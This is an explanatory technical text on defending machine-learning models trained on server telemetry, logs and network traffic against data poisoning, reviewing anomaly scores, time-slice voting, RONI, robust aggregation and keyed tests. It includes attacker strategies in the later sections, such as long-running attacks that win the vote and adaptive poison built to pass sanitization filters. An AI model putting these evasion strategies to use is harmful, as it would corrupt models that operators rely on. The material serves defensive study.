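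One anomaly score for a record x is dᵏ(x; D), its distance to the k-th nearest neighbour in a reference collection D. This score does not require the data to have a particular shape, so it works even when the records form several separate clusters. But if k = 5 and D already contains five similar poisoned records, the next one like them will look normal. The local outlier factor (LOF) is a variant that divides the density of records around x's neighbours by the density around x, which helps when some genuine regions are sparser than others. Neighbour methods need a lot of computation on large datasets. Comparing a week's million records with a million reference records takes a trillion distance calculations, but using a random sample of 20 reference records reduces that to 20 million.

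Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which the data vary most. If the columns of a matrix P hold those directions, the score is what remains of the record after projection onto them:

‖(x − μ) − PPᵀ(x − μ)‖.

Load, temperature and fan speed normally rise together, so a single direction may describe nearly all their variation. A hot server with a slow fan then has a large residual, but a record in which all three values are far too high in the usual proportions has almost none. Someone who controls a whole server can keep the values in proportion and so avoid a large residual.

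An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record into a short code and then rebuilds it. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error ‖x − g(f(x))‖², where f compresses the record x and g rebuilds it. Unlike PCA, an autoencoder can model curved patterns. The method assumes that the network accurately rebuilds only the kinds of records that were common in its training data, so if enough of that data is poisoned, the network can learn to rebuild the poisoned records too.

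Training loss, ℓ(h(x), y), is the error that a model h makes on record x with label y. If a fault predictor gives a server a 2% chance of failing and the label is "failed", the usual logarithmic loss is −ln 0.02 = 3.9, compared with 0.02 for the label "healthy". Loss is therefore a natural test for wrong labels, but difficult genuine records also have a high loss, and poison that the model has already learned to fit has a low one. Rousseeuw and Hubert illustrate the last problem with a regression on the temperature and brightness of 47 stars. Four giant stars pull the ordinary least-squares line so far that it slopes the wrong way, and their errors are no larger than those of some normal stars. Least trimmed squares avoids this by minimising the sum of only a user-chosen number of the smallest squared errors, so the line fits the majority and the giants have large errors.

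An isolation forest separates records with random cuts, each on one measurement, and counts how many cuts it takes to leave a record on its own. The score is

2^(−h(x)/c),

where h(x) is the average number of cuts over many random trees and c is the average to be expected for a sample of that size. With 256 records in each tree, c is about 10.2, so a record isolated after four cuts scores 0.76 and one that takes ten scores 0.51. The method assumes that anomalies are few and lie apart. It can miss a dense group of poisoned records, which takes many cuts to break up, and it is weak on records that are odd only in combination, such as the hot idle server.

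### Matching the score to the telemetry

Most of these scores require a fixed-length list of numbers as input, so the choice of score depends partly on how each kind of telemetry can be converted into such a list.

| Telemetry | Preparation | Scores to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics | Subtract the trend and the daily pattern | Median-based score for each metric; Mahalanobis distance or PCA residual for metrics that move together |
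| Event counts | Count each type of event per server per hour; take logarithms of large counts | PCA residual, isolation forest |
| Sequences of events | Cut into windows that preserve the order | Reconstruction error over a window; loss of a model that predicts the next or a missing event |
| Free text | Separate fixed wording from variable parts; convert to vectors with a language model | Distance to the k-th neighbour, clustering |

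Counting events discards their order, so a count-based score can't distinguish a login followed by a deletion from the reverse. For free text, the distance between vectors reflects similarity of wording and meaning, so the vector for a false report of a disk failure is very close to those for true ones.

### Setting the threshold

An operator who has records known to be genuine should score a sample of them and set the threshold at the value that only a fraction α exceed. With α = 1% and 1,000 trusted records, this is roughly the tenth-highest score. With α = 0.1%, the threshold depends on a single record, so a different sample could give a very different value. The sample should be separate from the data used to train the detector. An autoencoder reconstructs records it was trained on better than new ones, so a threshold based on its training data would be too low and would flag more than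 the intended 1% of genuine records.

A single threshold for the whole fleet treats server types unequally. Suppose hot-running servers send 5% of the genuine records, and the threshold flags the hottest 1% of all genuine records. If every flagged record comes from a hot-running server, those servers lose 20% of their genuine records. Meanwhile, a captured server that normally runs cooler can report a temperature far above its own normal range without reaching the threshold.

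Separate thresholds by server type and hour solve this but need much more trusted data. A type with 100 servers sends 50,000 records a week, which is about 2,100 for each hour of the day but only 300 for each hour of the week. A 1% threshold for Mondays at nine would depend on three records. If the operator first subtracts the daily pattern, as Hochenbaum and colleagues did, they can pool the hours and set one threshold for each server type.

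Some methods instead require the operator to remove a fixed percentage of records. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, criticise an earlier defence for this, because nobody knows the right percentage in advance and a wrong guess does most harm when there is no attack. If the fleet's operator removes the top 5% every week, a week without an attack loses 50,000 genuine records, probably including the rare faults that the model needs. Even if the score ranks all the false records at the top, the operator loses 30,000 genuine records along with the 20,000 false ones when the attacker sends 2% of the records, and misses half the false records when the attacker sends 10%.

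A threshold set from trusted data with α = 1% removes about 10,000 records in a quiet week, and more when there are more anomalies. If the screen usually flags 1% of records and one week it flags 3%, something has changed, though an attack is not the only possible cause.

### Testing distance scores against poisoned training points

Paudice and colleagues tested a defence of this kind on a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a straight boundary. The defender splits a small trusted sample by class and fits a separate outlier detector and threshold to each class. The defender then removes every new training record whose score exceeds the threshold for its label.

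One experiment used Spambase, a public collection of emails. Removing duplicates left 2,443 good messages and 1,657 spam messages, each described by the presence or absence of 54 words or symbols. Each of ten random splits had 200 messages to train the classifier and another 200 trusted messages for the detectors. In the other experiment, the classifier had to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of digit images with 784 pixels each. This experiment used 800 training images and 800 trusted images.

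The attack chose each poisoned point to maximise the classifier's error. The table gives the average share of test examples that the classifier got wrong. The poisoned points amount to 20% of the clean training set, so ν is 16.7%. Both filters use a 1% false alarm threshold.

| Training data | Spambase | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, no filter | 11.2% | 3.7% |
| Poisoned, no filter | 19.5% | 39.1% |
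| Poisoned, filtered by distance to the fifth neighbour | 11.4% | 7.0% |
| Poisoned, filtered by LOF | 11.1% | 7.9% |

The filter removed nearly all the damage on Spambase and most of it on MNIST. On clean data, the distance filter raised the error by only 0.2 percentage points on both sets. The variant that saves computation by taking the distance to the nearest of just 20 randomly sampled trusted points performed about as well.

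The attacker in this test knew the classifier and all its training data, but the attack did not take the filter into account. It could use any possible values, and the most damaging points lay far from the genuine records of their class. Paudice and colleagues also tried a cruder attack that flipped the labels of randomly chosen training messages but left the messages themselves unchanged. With 20% of the Spambase labels flipped, the error was 18.0% without a filter and 14.9% with one. The cruder attack therefore did less damage than the first when there was no filter, but more when there was one.

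The trusted sets were small, especially for Spambase. Its 200 trusted messages included about 120 good ones and 80 spam, so the 99th percentile for each class depends on one or two messages. The experiment shows that distance scores can stop an attack that isn't designed to evade them, even with little trusted data, but it is poor evidence that a 1% threshold would flag 1% of genuine records in production.

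### Cleaning system-call traces with DBSCAN

Zhang, Cushing and Grosso (2022), in *Defending OC-SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks*, used clustering to clean telemetry from running programs. Their intrusion detector reads system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. It counts how often each call occurs in a trace and passes the counts to a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary around normal traces and treats anything outside it as an intrusion.

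The cleaning method, DBSCAN, looks for dense regions. A trace is a core point if at least minPts others lie within a distance ε of it. A trace with fewer neighbours is a border point if any of those neighbours is a core point, and an outlier otherwise. If DBSCAN finds one cluster, the program deletes all the outliers. If DBSCAN finds several, the program raises an alarm for an expert. The researchers chose ε = 0.3 and minPts = 100 by searching for values that grouped known normal traces into a single cluster.

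The experiments covered three intrusions from ADFA-LD, a public set with 833 normal traces from a Linux server, and one intrusion against each of two databases, CouchDB and MongoDB. The training data contained 90% of the normal traces, plus attack traces numbering 5% to 20% of the normal ones. The test set held equal numbers of normal and attack traces, so guessing would score 50%. When the attacker inserted the traces furthest from the SVM's boundary, accuracy fell to as low as 50% with less than 10% poison. Cleaning the data restored accuracy to about its original level in every case. For an intrusion that adds a user account, accuracy after cleaning was 84% at every poisoning level, compared with 85% before the attack.

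The attackers knew the SVM's parameters and how it extracted features, but they chose traces for their effect on the SVM, not to evade DBSCAN. The defence also benefited from the small number of attack traces, since the public set has only 91 of the user-account intrusion. With minPts at 100, a group of poisoned traces separate from the normal ones needs about 100 members to count as a cluster. If the group is smaller, the program treats all its traces as outliers and deletes them.

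A balanced test would use about 83 of those 91 traces, leaving eight for the poison, but even 5% poison requires 37. The experiment therefore seems to have either used some test attacks as poison or repeated some traces. Training on attacks that also appear in the test would exaggerate the damage before cleaning, but it wouldn't explain why cleaning worked.

On the fleet of servers, the single-cluster rule would set off the alarm every week, because several hardware types doing different work would naturally form several clusters. The operator could cluster each type separately, but the attacker's 20,000 weekly records would easily exceed a minPts of 100, and they could form their own cluster or join the genuine one.

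### Recent comparisons on sensor data and logs

More elaborate detectors have not clearly displaced the older scores. *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) reviews work on time series and reports that simpler methods beat complex neural networks once researchers correct for flawed evaluations, and that a PCA-based reconstruction beats both. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) compares reconstruction methods and finds a plain autoencoder and a linear model among the top performers, with median run times of around one second. TimesNet, a larger network, took about a hundred times as long as PCA. These results call for some caution because many public test sets are too easy. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) cites Wu and Keogh's finding that one-line rules can identify the anomalies in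 most of the commonly used series.

Accuracy on clean data is also a poor guide to how a detector performs after training on poisoned data. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, trained 11 detectors on sensor readings from a water treatment testbed, with 44 measurements in each record. In two tests, they added attack records to the supposedly normal training data, choosing them at random in one and picking those closest to the centre of the normal data in the other. In a third test, they added noise to genuine records. The amounts ranged from 1% to 10% of the clean training set. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected and has a maximum of 1.

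| Detector | F1 after clean training | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on sequences | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| LOF | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Autoencoder on single records | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Distance to the fifth neighbour | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| One-class SVM | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| PCA residual | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | 0.73 | 0.13 |

Adding randomly chosen attack records equal to 1% of the training set cut the neighbour score from 0.85 to about 0.34. This fits how the score works, since a later attack needs only a few similar records in the reference data to look normal. The experiment may exaggerate the effect, though, because it split the readings at random for every detector except the sequence autoencoder. Readings taken moments apart could land on opposite sides of the split, so an attack record in the training data could be almost a copy of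 one in the test data.

The stable scores for PCA and isolation forests also depend on how they were tested. Ozbek and colleagues set every threshold on uncontaminated, labelled validation data, which an operator may not have. They did not optimise the poison against any detector, and they cite earlier work in which poisoning distorted PCA.

Results on logs are less favourable. *ContraLog* (2026) describes a detector that learns from normal log sequences. On HDFS, a set of logs from a distributed file system, its F1 fell only moderately with up to 2% mislabelled abnormal sequences in training, but dropped to 0.62 at 5%. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' *LogPurge* (2025), PCA and isolation forests trained on polluted logs from Liberty, a supercomputer, reached F1 of only 0.31 and 0.08. The paper has no results for them on clean logs, so pollution may not be the main cause of the low scores.

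LogPurge cleans logs by grouping similar sequences, using a language model to classify examples from each group, and discarding the groups classified as abnormal. It refines the model's instructions using mistakes on labelled validation data, so it needs some trusted labels. On BGL, logs from another supercomputer, LogPurge kept 83% of the normal sequences, compared with 40% for Pluto, a purely statistical method. Pluto's output was slightly purer, at 98.7% normal compared with 97.2%. On Liberty, a detector trained on data cleaned by LogPurge reached an F1 of 0.91.

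LogPurge's 98.74% is the average share of normal sequences in the cleaned data, but the paper's headline claim presents it, apparently by mistake, as the share of anomalies removed. For BGL, the published purity and retention figures imply that LogPurge removed about 85% of the anomalies. The anomalies also came from real faults rather than an attacker, and faults tend to produce bursts of similar messages that are easy to group together.

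BGL is difficult for other detectors too. *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025) found that several unsupervised methods scored poorly on it, even when 80% of the data was used for training and few normal lines in the test set were new. It concludes that the anomalies in BGL closely resemble normal lines, and recommends training with at least some labels for such data.

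## Cleaning data when no trusted sample exists

The distance filter of Paudice and colleagues relied on a few hundred messages known to be genuine, and LogPurge relied on labelled logs. An operator who has collected telemetry for years without checking it may have neither, because an attacker could have been sending false records the whole time. Several methods replace some or all of the trusted data with an assumption, such as that the poison fills only a few time periods or that most contributors are honest.

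### Voting among models trained on time slices

In *Data Sanitization* (2007), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues proposed a way to clean the training data of network intrusion detectors, and they tested it more thoroughly in *Casting out Demons* (2008). They reasoned that a given attack usually appears in a few short bursts. A worm, for example, spreads quickly until administrators patch or disconnect the infected machines. A detector trained on a few hours of traffic without the worm should therefore label it abnormal.

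The method has four steps:

1. Cut the training data into N slices of equal duration g.
2. Train a small anomaly detector, called a micro-model, on each slice.
3. Test every record with all N micro-models. The label Lᵢ is 1 if micro-model i finds the record abnormal and 0 if it does not. The record's score is (w₁L₁ + … + w_N L_N) / (w₁ + … + w_N), where wᵢ is the weight of micro-model i.
4. Drop every record whose score exceeds a threshold V, and train the final model on the rest.

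In simple voting, all weights are equal and the score is the fraction of micro-models that label the record abnormal. In weighted voting, each micro-model's weight is the number of records in its slice, so a model trained on little data counts for less. An attacker who floods a slice also increases the weight of that slice's micro-model, which is another reason to cap each sender's contribution.

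The micro-models can use any detector that sorts records into normal and abnormal. They can test either the records that trained them or a later batch. Testing a later batch saves storage, because the operator can delete each slice once its micro-model is trained.

### How a long attack wins the vote

Suppose the operator of the 2,000 servers cuts ten weeks of records into weekly slices and uses simple voting. For simplicity, assume each micro-model accepts any kind of record that appeared in its slice and labels every other kind abnormal.

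| Weeks in which this kind of record appears | Votes for "abnormal" | Score | V = 0.35 | V = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 of 10 | 0.8 | Dropped | Dropped |
| 3 | 7 of 10 | 0.7 | Dropped | Kept |
| 6 | 4 of 10 | 0.4 | Dropped | Kept |
| 7 | 3 of 10 | 0.3 | Kept | Kept |
| 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 | Kept | Kept |

If an attack has contaminated a fraction p of the micro-models, its records score 1 − p, and the method drops them only if 1 − p > V. Cretu and colleagues assume that any one attack contaminates only a minority of slices. With V = 0.35, the attacker in the example has to send the same kind of false record in seven of the ten weeks to keep those records from being dropped. The 40 captured servers already send records every week, so the attacker needs more time but no further access. The method has no formal guarantee like the one available from voting among models trained on separate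 sources.

The table also applies to genuine records, so a real fault that occurs in two of the ten weeks gets the same score as a two-week attack. Cretu and colleagues acknowledge that their cleaning removes rare legitimate events. Raising V to 0.75 keeps a fault seen in three weeks, but it also keeps an attack that lasts three weeks.

Short slices cause a similar problem with daily routines. A backup job that runs for an hour every night falls in only one of the day's eight three-hour slices, so it would score 0.875 and be removed from the training data. Slices of a day or a week avoid this but leave fewer micro-models to vote.

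### Results on network traffic

Cretu and colleagues used 500 hours of real traffic, about four million packets, from three hosts called www1, www and lists. They split the first 300 hours into three-hour slices and built a micro-model from each, for a total of 100. They cleaned the next 100 hours, trained the final detector on them, and tested it on the last 100 hours. For www1, the busiest host, the test data held about 775,000 packets, including 99 from attacks on phpBB, a web forum program. They tried the method with two existing detectors, Anagram and Payl, which both learn from short sequences of bytes.

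| Detector and host | Attack packets detected, before → after cleaning | False alarm rate, before → after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% → 100% | 0.07% → 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% → 100% | 0.01% → 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% → 100% | 0.04% → 0.10% |
| Payl, www1 | 0% → 77% | 0.84% → 6.64% |
| Payl, www | 40% → 61% | 6.02% → 10.43% |
| Payl, lists | 64% → 87% | 64.14% → 2.40% |

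Anagram detected nothing before cleaning because its training traffic contained the same attacks. Cleaning fixed this but slightly raised its false alarms. Payl improved less, partly because some of the attacks resembled ordinary traffic in the features it measures. Its false alarms on lists fell sharply because cleaning removed one group of packets, all of the same length, that had distorted the original model.

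These rates cover only the attacks that the researchers found in the traffic, since nobody had a complete list. The reported results also use the values of V that gave the best detection, which were between 0.15 and 0.45. Finding those values required known attacks to test against, so an operator without any would have to guess. The number of slices also affected the false alarm rate, which for Anagram on www1 was 99% when a single micro-model cleaned the data and 0.09% when all 100 voted.

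The researchers also tested the long attack. They put the same attack packet into every slice and into the data to be cleaned, and set V to 0.35. Detection fell from 100% on all three hosts to between 29% and 38%.

A persistent attack that kept changing its form failed. The researchers used a program to rewrite the attack code for every sample and added 20 samples to each of the 100 slices. All the micro-models still labelled 100 further samples abnormal, because the samples had little in common. This result is only modestly reassuring for telemetry, because someone who wants a fault predictor to accept a particular error rate has to keep sending records that show that rate, and those records will resemble each other.

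### Help from other sites

A site can train a second model on the records that the vote rejects, and this model then describes abnormal data at that site. Cretu and colleagues proposed that sites exchange these models. If an attack appears in every slice of one site's data but in only a few slices of another's, the first site can use the other site's model to find and remove the attack data.

Each test poisoned one of the three hosts and left the other two clean. Average detection on the poisoned hosts was 45% to 52% before the exchange and 100% after it. Deleting everything that the other hosts flagged as abnormal took less than half a minute but raised the false alarm rate, which reached 0.71% on www. Rechecking the training packets one by one took 11 to 33 minutes and kept the rate at 0.26% or below.

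The exchange works only if some other site saw the attack and filtered it out. Sites also differ, so one site's normal traffic can look abnormal at another. A dishonest partner could also list normal traffic as abnormal to get it deleted. Cretu and colleagues suggest sending disputed packets to a closely monitored copy of the server to see whether they do harm, but there is no obvious equivalent for a disputed temperature reading.

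### Rejecting records by their measured effect

Nelson and colleagues, whose attack on the SpamBayes filter needed only 1% of the training messages, also proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). To judge a candidate message, the operator draws 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the existing pool. The operator trains the filter on the 20 messages with and without the candidate, then compares the errors on the validation messages. The operator runs this trial five times with different random draws and rejects the candidate if it made the filter substantially worse on average.

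The training sets are tiny because a single message can have a large effect in a set of 21 but has almost no measurable effect in a set of 10,000.

The test used 120 ordinary spam messages and 105 attack messages that contained huge lists of common words. Every attack message reduced the number of good messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, out of about 25 in each validation set. No ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between those values rejects every attack message and no ordinary spam. The researchers call the experiment preliminary. Because all 120 ordinary messages were spam, it didn't measure how often RONI would reject legitimate mail.

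Running five trials, each with and without the candidate, takes ten training runs. Reusing the same five base sets for all candidates reduces this to five runs per candidate, plus five at the start. For the fleet's million weekly records, that is about five million runs, or 58 days at one second each. Judging each server's records as a batch would take about 10,000 runs, or less than three hours at the same speed.

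RONI can miss records that are harmful only in combination. Suppose a fault predictor gives each server the majority label of its five nearest neighbours in the training data, and a server that is about to fail has five neighbours labelled "failed". If one false record labelled "healthy" replaces one of those neighbours, the majority is still "failed", by four to one, but three such records change it to "healthy", by three to two. An operator who tests the three records separately will see no change in the prediction and accept them all. Testing each server's records as a group would catch them if one server sent all three, but not if three captured servers sent one each.

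RONI also misses harm to a target that is absent from the validation set. Nelson and colleagues found that it could not distinguish ordinary spam from the messages of their focused attack, which aims to block one particular future email. Even when the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in the target email, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets.

The validation records must be mostly genuine as well. If 2% of the fleet's records are false, a random validation set of 50 contains one false record on average. If the set is drawn from the hardware type where the attacker writes 40% of the records, it contains 20 on average, and training on another false record could appear to improve the model.

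### Comparing contributors in the F-Secure study

Operators can also compare the sources of the data. Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020), in *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*, studied this on a model developed at F-Secure, a Finnish security company. The model learns which programs normally start which others. Each computer counts its own program launches and sends the counts to a central server, which adds them up. Apart from smoothing constants, the score for program A starting program B is

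P(A starts B) / [P(A starts any program) × P(any program starts B)].

A low score means the pair occurs less often than the popularity of the two programs would suggest. Patel (2021), in *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment*, gives the example of Microsoft Word starting the Windows command prompt. Although both programs are common, this pair is uncommon and a strong sign of a malicious document. The model sorts pairs into ten categories, from 1 for ordinary pairs to 10 for the most suspicious.

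An attacker who controls a contributing computer can make a suspicious pair look ordinary by reporting thousands of launches that never happened. Marchal and colleagues simulated this with one day's counts from 3,149 computers. They chose five target pairs in categories 6 and 7, each of which one to five computers had genuinely reported. A single attacker moved four of the pairs to category 1 and the other to category 2.

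#### What robust aggregation added

Robust aggregation combines contributions while limiting the influence of any one. Marchal and colleagues tried the median count for each pair, and a trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the highest counts before averaging. They also tried normalisation, which scales every computer's contribution to the same total. The table shows which categories the target pairs ended up in. High numbers mean the defence worked.

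| Aggregation | 1 attacker | 5 attackers | 10 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (no defence) | 1–2 | 1 | 1 |
| Normalisation | 1–3 | 1–2 | Not reported |
| Trimmed mean, top 10% dropped | 1–2 | 1–2 | Not reported |
| Trimmed mean, top 50% dropped | 4–5 | 1, except one pair at 4 | 1 |
| Median | 5 | 1, except one pair at 5 | 1 |

Ten attackers are 0.3% of the computers, but they are a majority of those that report any of these pairs. The one pair that survived five attackers had five genuine computers reporting it, and Marchal and colleagues note that it would not have survived a sixth attacker. Including the computers that report zero would not help, because most pairs appear on fewer than ten computers, so their median would be zero.

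In another attack, the attacker reported many unrelated rare pairs, which made the target look less unusual by comparison. This typically moved the target from category 6 to category 4, and none of the aggregation methods fully prevented it.

Robust aggregation also changed the model when there was no attack. Among pairs that either the original or the altered model placed in category 1 or 2, the average shift was between 0.75 and 1.13 categories. Some pairs moved by as many as five categories, which can make a suspicious pair look ordinary even without an attack.

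The same difficulty would affect a fault predictor. If only three honest servers report a particular firmware fault, four compromised servers can outnumber them in the data on that fault, no matter how many thousands of other servers there are.

#### Which poisoned contributions were detectable

Marchal and colleagues had more success with detectors that remove whole contributions before the server adds up the rest. They summarised each computer's contribution in 18 numbers, two for each category from 2 to 10. One is the share of the computer's launches that fall in the category, and the other is the share due to the category's most frequent pair. Inflating one rare pair or inventing many rare pairs raises at least one of these numbers.

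AUROR, an existing method, groups contributions without needing a sample of poisoned or trusted ones. For each number in the contributions, it splits them into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspicious. In this study, it removed any contribution that fell in the suspicious cluster at least four times. The researchers' own method, EE-detection, fits an ellipse around normal contributions and flags those outside it. Unlike AUROR, it needs trusted data, for which the researchers used 18,291 contributions from the previous week that they presumed to be genuine.

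When 1,000 of the contributions were poisoned, EE-detection found all of them for every target pair and both attacks. AUROR found 87% to 100% of those with an inflated pair and 66% to 96% of those with unrelated pairs. Splitting the inflated count across 50 computers made little difference to EE-detection, which missed only one contribution across the five cases. AUROR found only 7 of the 50 in its worst case. It also flagged more than 500 genuine contributions, because it always forms two groups, even when there is almost nothing to separate.

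Even when 50 computers split the work, each must report many false launches. The target that needed the fewest required about 14,500 in total, or 290 per computer, while that pair had only five genuine launches. Each computer in a larger group could send fewer, but the study did not test groups of more than 50.

The detection and false alarm results for EE-detection were partly measured at different settings. The tests with an inflated pair used a setting that flagged 6.1% of genuine contributions in a separate week of data. A three-month live run used a more tolerant setting, which flagged between 0.05% and 0.2% of about 40,000 contributions a day. In a smaller test, the tolerant setting still found 4,477 of 4,500 poisoned contributions. But the researchers had designed the 18 numbers around attacks they had built themselves, and they had not tried to make those attacks keep the numbers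 normal. Patel expects the method to detect unfamiliar attacks too, which is plausible but untested.

The live run included no known attacks, so it mainly measured false alarms. Marchal and colleagues examined 20 computers that the detector had flagged repeatedly. Fifteen were servers doing maintenance, machines running rare software, or machines with recent installations or updates. One was malfunctioning, two were undergoing security tests, and one belonged to someone whose work included analysing malicious software. The last had nothing unusual about it. The detector ran for all three months without retraining, which gave an attacker fewer opportunities to poison it.

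### Tests with a secret key

An attacker who knows which statistic the operator checks can choose false records that leave it unchanged. *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests Protecting Machine Learning From Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Chu and colleagues, 2020) shows this with the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one set tend to be higher than those in another. The genuine values came from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and the false values were all either −15 or 15. A genuine value was still higher than a false one about half the time, so with a million values in each set, the test returned a p-value of 0.99, meaning no evidence of a difference.

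Their remedy is to transform both sets with a secret random polynomial before the test. If the polynomial is x², the false values all become 225, higher than practically every genuine value, and the test detects them easily. If it is x³, the order of the values doesn't change and the test still misses them. The operator therefore uses several polynomials, chooses new ones each time, and combines the results.

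Cheng and colleagues used nine polynomials and ran 1,000 simulations for each of four versions of the attack. The combined p-values stayed close to zero for false data, while genuine data were not noticeably affected. They combined the tests with Stouffer's method, which converts each p-value to a standard score z and computes

Z = (z₁ + … + z₉) / √9.

This formula assumes the tests are independent, but all nine examine the same records. If each gives an unremarkable z of 1, the combined score is 3, which looks like strong evidence even if they all picked up the same chance variation. An operator should therefore measure the false alarm rate on genuine data instead of relying on the formula.

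The method needs a safe reference set, so it does not solve the problem of having no trusted data. The operator could compare servers or weeks with one another, but would have to assume that most of them are honest. In the simulations, each batch contained 50 values from a simple bell curve, either all genuine or all false. If only one of the 50 were false, the result would hardly change. With a batch of a million records, the method could detect a 2% share of false ones, but it could also pick up harmless differences, such as a busier week. Testing each server's 500 weekly records separately would suit the fleet better, because a captured server may send only false records.

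Keeping the polynomial secret prevents the attacker from tailoring records to one known test. Secrecy helps less if the attacker can watch the model between updates, because a change in its behaviour may show that a batch got through. If the attacker's values have the same distribution as the genuine ones, they will pass the test whichever polynomial the operator chooses, because any transformation affects both sets in the same way.

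## Poison that passes as ordinary data

The screens described so far did best against attackers who didn't try to evade them. An adaptive attacker knows how the screen works and looks for records that pass the screen but still change the model.

### The attacker's constraint

Let C be the genuine training records, P the attacker's records, and h(C ∪ P) the model that results from training on both. The adaptive attacker wants to choose P so as to

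maximise H(h(C ∪ P)), subject to s(x) ≤ τ for every x in P, and |P| ≤ N.

H is the harm the attacker wants, such as a higher error rate, s is the anomaly score, τ is the threshold, and N is the largest number of records the attacker can send. A stricter screen leaves the attacker fewer records that would pass, and a cap on senders lowers N.

Suppose a very simple fault predictor takes the mean number of disk errors per hour for healthy servers (2) and for failing servers (12), and sets its boundary halfway between them, at 7. The operator discards any record labelled "healthy" with more than 6 errors. An attacker who writes 2% of the healthy-labelled records can set the error count in each to 6. This raises the healthy mean to 2.08 and the boundary to 7.04, which hardly matters. Without the filter, the same attacker could set each count to 100 and move the boundary to 7.98.

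But if the attacker writes 40% of the healthy-labelled records, as might happen within a single hardware type, reporting 6 errors an hour moves the boundary to 7.8 despite the filter. A server with 7.5 errors an hour would pass as healthy. The filter limits how far each false record can shift the boundary, but the total shift still grows with the number of false records.

### Five detectors against an attacker who knew them

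The best-known test of such attacks is now several years old. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, attacked linear classifiers behind five detectors:

- distance from the centre of the record's own class
- the same distance measured only along the line between the two class centres
- training loss
- the residual after projection onto the main directions of the data
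- distance to the fifth nearest neighbour

The defender fitted each detector to the clean and poisoned data together, discarded the highest-scoring 5% of each class, and trained on the rest. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method, but not which detector the defender would use, so the poisoned examples had to evade all five. There were 3% as many poisoned examples as clean ones, so ν is 2.9%. The table gives the classifier's error under whichever detector protected it best.

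| Data | Clean examples | Poisoned examples | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails (spam or not) | 4,137 | 124 | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB reviews (favourable or not) | 25,000 | 750 | 12% | 29% |
| Dogfish photographs (dog or fish) | 1,800 | 54 | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST digits (1 or 7) | 13,007 | 390 | 1% | About the same |

Koh and colleagues developed three attacks but tried only one of them on the two image sets. They also ran older attacks that don't account for defences, and none of those got past the filters. A defender who had tested only the older attacks would have concluded that the filters worked.

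The detectors failed for opposite reasons. Some are so sensitive to a few records that a tight group of false ones can mask itself. The simplest case is the neighbour score, because the false records are one another's near neighbours. Such a group can also pull the main directions of the data towards itself, which shrinks its residual. The classifier also fits such a group more readily, because fitting one member fits them all, so the group's training loss falls.

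A detector that measures distance from a class centre has the opposite weakness. When only 3% of the data is false, the centre barely moves, so the attacker gains nothing by grouping records together. But this stability lets the attacker predict almost exactly which records the detector will accept and choose the most damaging ones. Koh and colleagues found that updating this prediction during the attack raised the error by only a few percentage points compared with making it once from the clean data.

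Grouping the poisoned records does not weaken the attack either. For two common linear classifiers, Koh and colleagues proved that if the accepted region for each class is convex (it contains the straight line segment between any two of its points), the attacker needs only two distinct records, one per class, repeated as often as necessary. Deleting exact duplicates is a poor remedy because small random differences between the copies would defeat it. It would also remove legitimate telemetry, which contains many duplicates because a healthy disk reports zero errors hour after hour.

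Removing the centre-distance filter would have let the attacker change the model arbitrarily, whereas the neighbour and projection filters added almost nothing. The loss filter became much more effective when the defender used a different training algorithm or loss function from the one the attacker expected. This suggests that keeping such details private helps somewhat, though an attacker can respond by aiming for lower loss to leave a wider margin. Using stronger regularisation, a penalty that stops a model from relying heavily on any one feature, as a defence tended to increase the error under the centre-distance filter. Koh and colleagues think it makes the model less able to fit the few poisoned examples and the clean ones at the same time.

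The attacker in these experiments knew more than most real attackers would. The poisoned emails were also only lists of word counts, which might not correspond to any grammatical sentence, so a person reading them could have noticed something wrong. A human reader is less likely to catch poisoned telemetry, because a row of plausible sensor values has no grammar to check and nobody reads a million rows a week.

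### What a fixed filter can guarantee

The MNIST digits resisted because of a property that can be measured in advance. In an earlier paper, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated an upper limit on the damage that any indiscriminate attack could do to a classifier behind a given filter. If the poisoned records number ε times the clean ones, the classifier's average loss on clean data is at most

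(average loss of θ on clean data) + ε × (largest loss of θ on any record the filter accepts),

where θ can be any model of the same type. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned records together, so the trained model's total can't exceed that of θ. Since losses are never negative, its loss on the clean records alone can't exceed that total either. The defender searches for the θ that gives the lowest limit.

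For example, suppose some model has an average loss of 0.05 on clean data and a loss of at most 0.2 on anything the filter accepts. With ε = 0.3, the limit is 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.11. No attack can exceed this limit, including attacks nobody has invented yet, and no set of experiments could establish that.

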